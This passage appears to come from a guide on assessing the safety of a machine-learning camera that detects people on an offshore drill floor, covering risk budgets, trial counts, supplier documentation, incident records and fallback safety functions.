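The comparison should cover the risk today, the risk with the best conventional improvement, and the risk with machine learning. Companies tend to leave out the second. A gate that locks while the pipe is moving may cost less than the camera and reduce the risk more. The cost of machine learning should also include any new protection it makes necessary. Markussen and colleagues give the example of a process whose operators trigger the shutdown by hand. Once AI controls the process, the operators may no longer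 notice trouble in time, and the company may have to install extra sensors and an automatic shutdown.

Another difficulty, which Ringstad and colleagues raise, is whether to measure the model alone, the person alone or both together. For a safety case, both have to be measured together, after the person has got used to the model, because a detector that spots more people than the driller does can still leave the crew less safe if the driller stops looking.

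### The detector's share of the risk budget

Suppose that people enter the machine's zone once a year while the pipe is moving. The existing protection layers fail one time in 1,000, and anyone they fail to protect gets hurt. The company will tolerate one such event in 10,000 years. The expected number of harmful events per year is

n × q × d

where n is the number of entries per year, q is the chance that the existing layers fail, and d is the chance that the detector also fails when they do. Without a detector, d is 1 and the result is one event in 1,000 years, ten times the target. A detector with a PFD of 0.1 brings it down to one in 10,000 years, which meets the target with no margin.

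| Situation | d | Harmful events | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | One in 1,000 years | 10 times |
| Detector works as claimed | 0.1 | One in 10,000 years | Equal |
| Detector misses half the cases in which the other layers fail | 0.5 | One in 2,000 years | 5 times |
| Detector works as claimed but is off 10% of the time | 0.19 | One in about 5,300 years | 1.9 times |
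| Detector works as claimed, but people enter ten times a year | 0.1 | One in 1,000 years | 10 times |

The third row shows the most worrying case. The other layers are most likely to fail on a rainy night, when the driller can't see the floor and somebody has left a gate open. The camera's view is also poor then. Such nights account for only one entry in 1,000, so missing half of those entries adds just 0.05 percentage points to the detector's average miss rate. The supplier can therefore truthfully report a PFD below 0.1 while the risk is five times the target.

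A few trials can reveal this error. A detector that misses half of such entries has a 3% chance of getting through five of them without a miss, if the team stages them on different nights. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than one in ten, the team needs 29 trials without a miss. Both figures apply only to trials in the conditions that defeat the other layers, so trials on a dry afternoon would not count towards either.

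An adequate claim therefore consists of a number, the conditions in which it holds and a written calculation that states what the company assumed about the other layers and counts each layer only once. If the detector only alerts the driller, its benefit depends on the driller pressing the stop button, which may already be among the existing layers. Markussen and colleagues note that the standards recommend crediting a barrier that people have to activate with a risk reduction of at most a factor of ten. The company can't claim a factor of ten for the driller's response and another for the alert that prompts it.

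To answer the fifth question, the company should list each layer that still works when the detector fails, and check that it has its own power, sensors and computer. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override running on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent barrier. In the example, the risk with only the remaining layers is ten times the target. The company might accept that risk for the two days it takes to replace a broken camera, but not for a whole winter. It should write down how long it will accept the risk before a camera breaks.

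### When the detector is off, and who is watching

No camera works in every condition, so somebody has to decide when to stop relying on it. In the fourth row of the table, the detector is off for a tenth of the time and the pipe keeps moving, so the detector would have to be perfect the rest of the time for the company to meet its target. The company can avoid this by stopping the pipe whenever the detector is off, or by putting a guard on the gate.

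An adequate answer includes limits that an instrument can measure, such as a minimum light level, and what the machine does when a limit is crossed. It also includes an estimate of how many working hours will be lost each year, because a crew that loses an hour of every night shift will look for a way around the rule. The answer should cover emergencies too, because Havtil expects test criteria to cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation. During a gas leak, the drill floor may have emergency lighting, smoke and people running, and a detector's training data may include none of these if it came from ordinary shifts.

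Many companies say only that the driller supervises the system, and experiments on supervision give good reason to ask for more detail. A better answer would specify who watches, on which screen, with what other duties and with how many seconds to react. It would also include the results of a trial in which the detector failed silently and the crew had to notice. Markussen and colleagues think that an operator who has to catch such failures mostly needs deep knowledge of the process, which will usually help more than knowing how the AI works.

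Lootz and colleagues found that risk assessments tend to consider one person with one system, although a driller's cabin holds several people and a lot of equipment. The 737 MAX showed why the team should test the driller's reaction with the other alarms sounding. Sometimes nobody can react in time, which is acceptable if the safety case does not rely on supervision.

Technical safeguards alone may not make a system safer. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) considers a model that warns a control room if leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. When engineers add a monitor for the model and a check on its input data, an ordinary risk calculation shows an improvement. But the operators must then weigh the model, the monitor and their own judgement, which may all disagree. Without new training and procedures, the extra safeguards could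 make the system more dangerous.

The paper proposes adjusting the calculated risk by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how well the people, the technology and the organisation fit together. Nobody has validated a way to measure this number. As a simple multiplier, it could at most double the calculated risk, but missed events rose far more than that in the simulated flying task. The warning about poor fit is sound, but a risk manager should leave the number out of the safety case for now.

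### What the supplier hands over, and what counts as a change

A contractor that buys the detector still has to show that it is safe. Havtil expects companies that buy or modify an AI system to obtain technical documentation, including what data the system uses and how its developers trained, tested and validated it. It is best to request this documentation before signing the contract, because the supplier has little reason to help afterwards.

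For the person detector, the contractor should ask for at least the following:

- where, when and in what weather the supplier collected the training and test images
- the number of people missed in each condition, as well as the average
- the known weaknesses, and how many earlier versions failed the final test
- a version number that the contractor can read on the installed device
- a promise not to update the model without the contractor's consent
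- the name of whoever will maintain the model, and for how long

Suppliers may refuse some of this to protect trade secrets. The contractor can then treat the detector as a black box and rely on its own staged trials, but it will need more trials and will know less about where to look for faults. If the supplier wants to train on the contractor's own video, the contract should also specify who checks the labels. Lootz and colleagues heard of suppliers using customers' data without making sure that it was representative or correctly labelled.

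Retraining is the obvious reason to reassess a system, since trials of the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. Changes that leave the software untouched can be just as serious.

| Change | What the company should redo |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The staged trials, on the new version |
| The crew get new rain gear, or the rig gets new floodlights | Trials with that gear or in that light |
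| A faster pipe handler arrives, or somebody moves the camera | The distance calculation, and trials at the edge of the zone |
| The company installs the detector on another rig | A check of the operating conditions, then trials on that rig |
| People enter more often than the calculation assumed | The risk budget |
| An alert becomes an automatic stop | The whole safety case for the function |

Risk managers also need to settle how long a trial can last. Equinor had trouble with Novos because the system spread to more rigs while its qualification made no progress. A company can prevent this by giving every trial an end date and a maximum number of sites. When the trial reaches either limit, the system must pass its assessment or be removed.

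### What the company records, and who can pull the plug

Since the industry has no definition of an AI incident, each company has to write its own before the detector goes live. On the drill floor, the crew might report every person the detector missed, every needless stop, and every time the pipe moved with the detector switched off. Each report should include the video and the model version. In the presentation *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, Havtil specialist Bergh lists automatic logging among the things that AI in safety-related systems needs.

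These records can test the detector's overall miss rate if they are pooled across many rigs. With one entry a year and a miss rate of one in ten, a single rig would have about one miss in ten years, which is almost no evidence. A hundred rigs would have about ten misses a year, so 20 in one year would be strong evidence that the detector is worse than claimed. But the risk budget depends most on how often the detector misses people when the other layers have also failed, and even across 100 rigs, those layers would fail only about once in ten years. The company can't wait that long for evidence, so it should repeat the staged night-time trials every year.

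Reports also need to reach someone with the authority to act on them. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* describes too little contact between developers and the companies' own safety experts. If reports of missed people go only to the supplier's software team, the team may only use them as training images for the next version while the old one keeps monitoring the zone.

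The last decision is who can take the detector out of service. At least one person on every shift should be able to switch to the fallback without asking the office. A driller who needs permission will hesitate at night, particularly if drilling stops until somebody answers. Somebody on land also needs the power to suspend the detector on every rig at once, because identical copies can share a fault. The company should set the thresholds for doing so, for example two missed people in a month, before anyone is under pressure to explain the misses away.

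It also has to be practical to stop using the detector. If the contractor has sold the light curtains and cut the crew, it can't switch off the detector without shutting down the rig. The old safeguards should therefore stay in place until the detector has been through at least one winter and the company has practised working without the detector.

### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Much of this effort goes into showing that the detector works. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) think companies can often avoid this task. They work at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and presented their paper, *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, at ESREL, the European safety conference where Lootz and colleagues presented theirs.

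One argument is that AI is software, so a safety-critical AI needs as much assurance as any other safety-critical program. Testing alone can't provide that assurance, so developers have to use only types of model that they can analyse, control what the model learns, or discard any output that breaks a set of rules. All of these restrictions make the AI less capable, and the last limits it to what the rules allow. Yet companies mostly want AI for reasons other than safety, such as speed or smoother operation. They would do better to use a simple conventional system for safety, so that the AI can do its job without these restrictions.

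Winther and Fredriksen prefer to add the AI to a machine that already has an old control program and an independent safety function. Engineers also add a monitor that can hand control back to the old program, much as in Simplex. If the AI and the monitor both fail, the safety function shuts the machine down. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the safety case then only has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot affect the safety function. The AI could even keep learning during operation, because this argument does not depend on how it works. AI errors cause unwanted stops, which they call a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

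How well this works depends on where the learned component goes. Suppose the existing layers in the earlier example are a light curtain that fails one time in 100 and a driller who fails one time in ten.

**Machine learning added to existing protection.** The contractor keeps the curtain and adds the camera. If the curtain and the driller already met the target, the camera's misses would leave the crew no worse off, as long as the camera could not disable the curtain and nobody became less careful because of it. In the example, however, the risk without the camera is ten times the target, so the contractor has to show that the detector reduces it by a factor of ten, even though the AI is only an addition. This is a modest claim, and 29 trials in the right conditions may support it.

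**Machine learning replacing existing protection.** Here the contractor removes the curtain. If the detector misses one person in ten and the driller fails one time in ten, somebody gets hurt once in 100 years, which is 100 times the target rate. To meet the target, the detector could miss only one person in 1,000, which raises the required number of clean trials from 29 to 2,995. Safety now depends on the AI itself, and the argument is useful only as a reason to keep the curtain.

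**Machine learning controlling a process with independent protection.** Learned software steers the pipe, and the curtain and some hard-wired position limits stop it. Winther and Fredriksen have this case in mind, and their argument is strongest here because a reviewer can assess the curtain and the limits by established methods without examining the model.

The AI's behaviour still affects the accident rate. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards do not let an analyst assume fewer than one dangerous fault in ten years for an ordinary control system. Suppose the old controller sent the pipe somewhere dangerous once in ten years and the safety function fails one time in 1,000. That gives one accident in 10,000 years. If the learned controller makes the same error once a month, the safety function has to act 120 times as often, and the result is one accident in about 83 years, even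 though the safety function is as reliable as before.

The monitor and the old program are there to prevent this. Winther and Fredriksen use them to keep unwanted stops rare, but the calculation shows that the safety claim also depends on them. The safety case therefore needs a fourth number, the highest acceptable rate of demands on the safety function, and the company should take the AI out of operation when the machine exceeds that rate.

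### Where the argument fails

Winther and Fredriksen think that a company can upgrade many systems to AI even if they lack an independent safety function, provided it can support three claims. The first is that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over to the old program before the system becomes unsafe. The second is that the old program can recover from that point. The third is that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail. Whether the company can support these claims depends on how quickly the process can change. A tank that fills over an hour leaves plenty of time to hand over, but a swinging pipe may leave less than a second.

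A process that nobody can safely switch off is a harder case. Markussen and colleagues mention dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs thrusters to hold a floating rig over its well, and ballasting, in which pumps move water between tanks to keep the rig level. If the learned controller goes wrong, cutting the power leaves the rig drifting or listing, so the company needs a second controller that can take over at any moment, in any weather. Often a person has to decide when to switch, so the company still faces the problem of human supervision.

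The argument also fails if no simple instrument can recognise the danger. Bergh describes an AI that is supposed to carry out a series of commands when gas or oil starts to push into a well, an event drillers call a kick. If the training data lacked the combination of readings that a particular kick produces, the AI may not recognise it and will do nothing. A separate gauge that compares the flow into the well with the flow out could still raise an alarm. There may be no simple instrument that can detect a worker without a tag on an open drill floor, which is why the contractor wanted the camera.

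Whether a simpler device can replace AI depends heavily on the site. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could follow a cable buried in the road to stay in its lane, and use radar or laser sensors and simple rules to avoid collisions, so neither function would need AI. They accept that AI may still be the only realistic option for autonomous driving, and no carmaker can bury a cable in every road. A drilling contractor owns its drill floor and can install cables, mats, gates and curtains wherever it likes, so it has much less justification than a carmaker for using AI where a simpler device could do the job.

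The paper does not cover how people and AI interact, which is a large omission for any design that includes a driller. Unlike an independent curtain, an independent driller behaves differently once the crew start to trust the camera.

If none of the simpler arrangements works, Markussen and colleagues conclude that the company must either keep people out of the area while the machine runs or develop the control function itself to a high level of integrity, as aircraft and railway suppliers do. Those suppliers spread the cost over many identical systems, and few people in Norway have experience with the method. For most drilling contractors, keeping people away from the pipe will be much cheaper.
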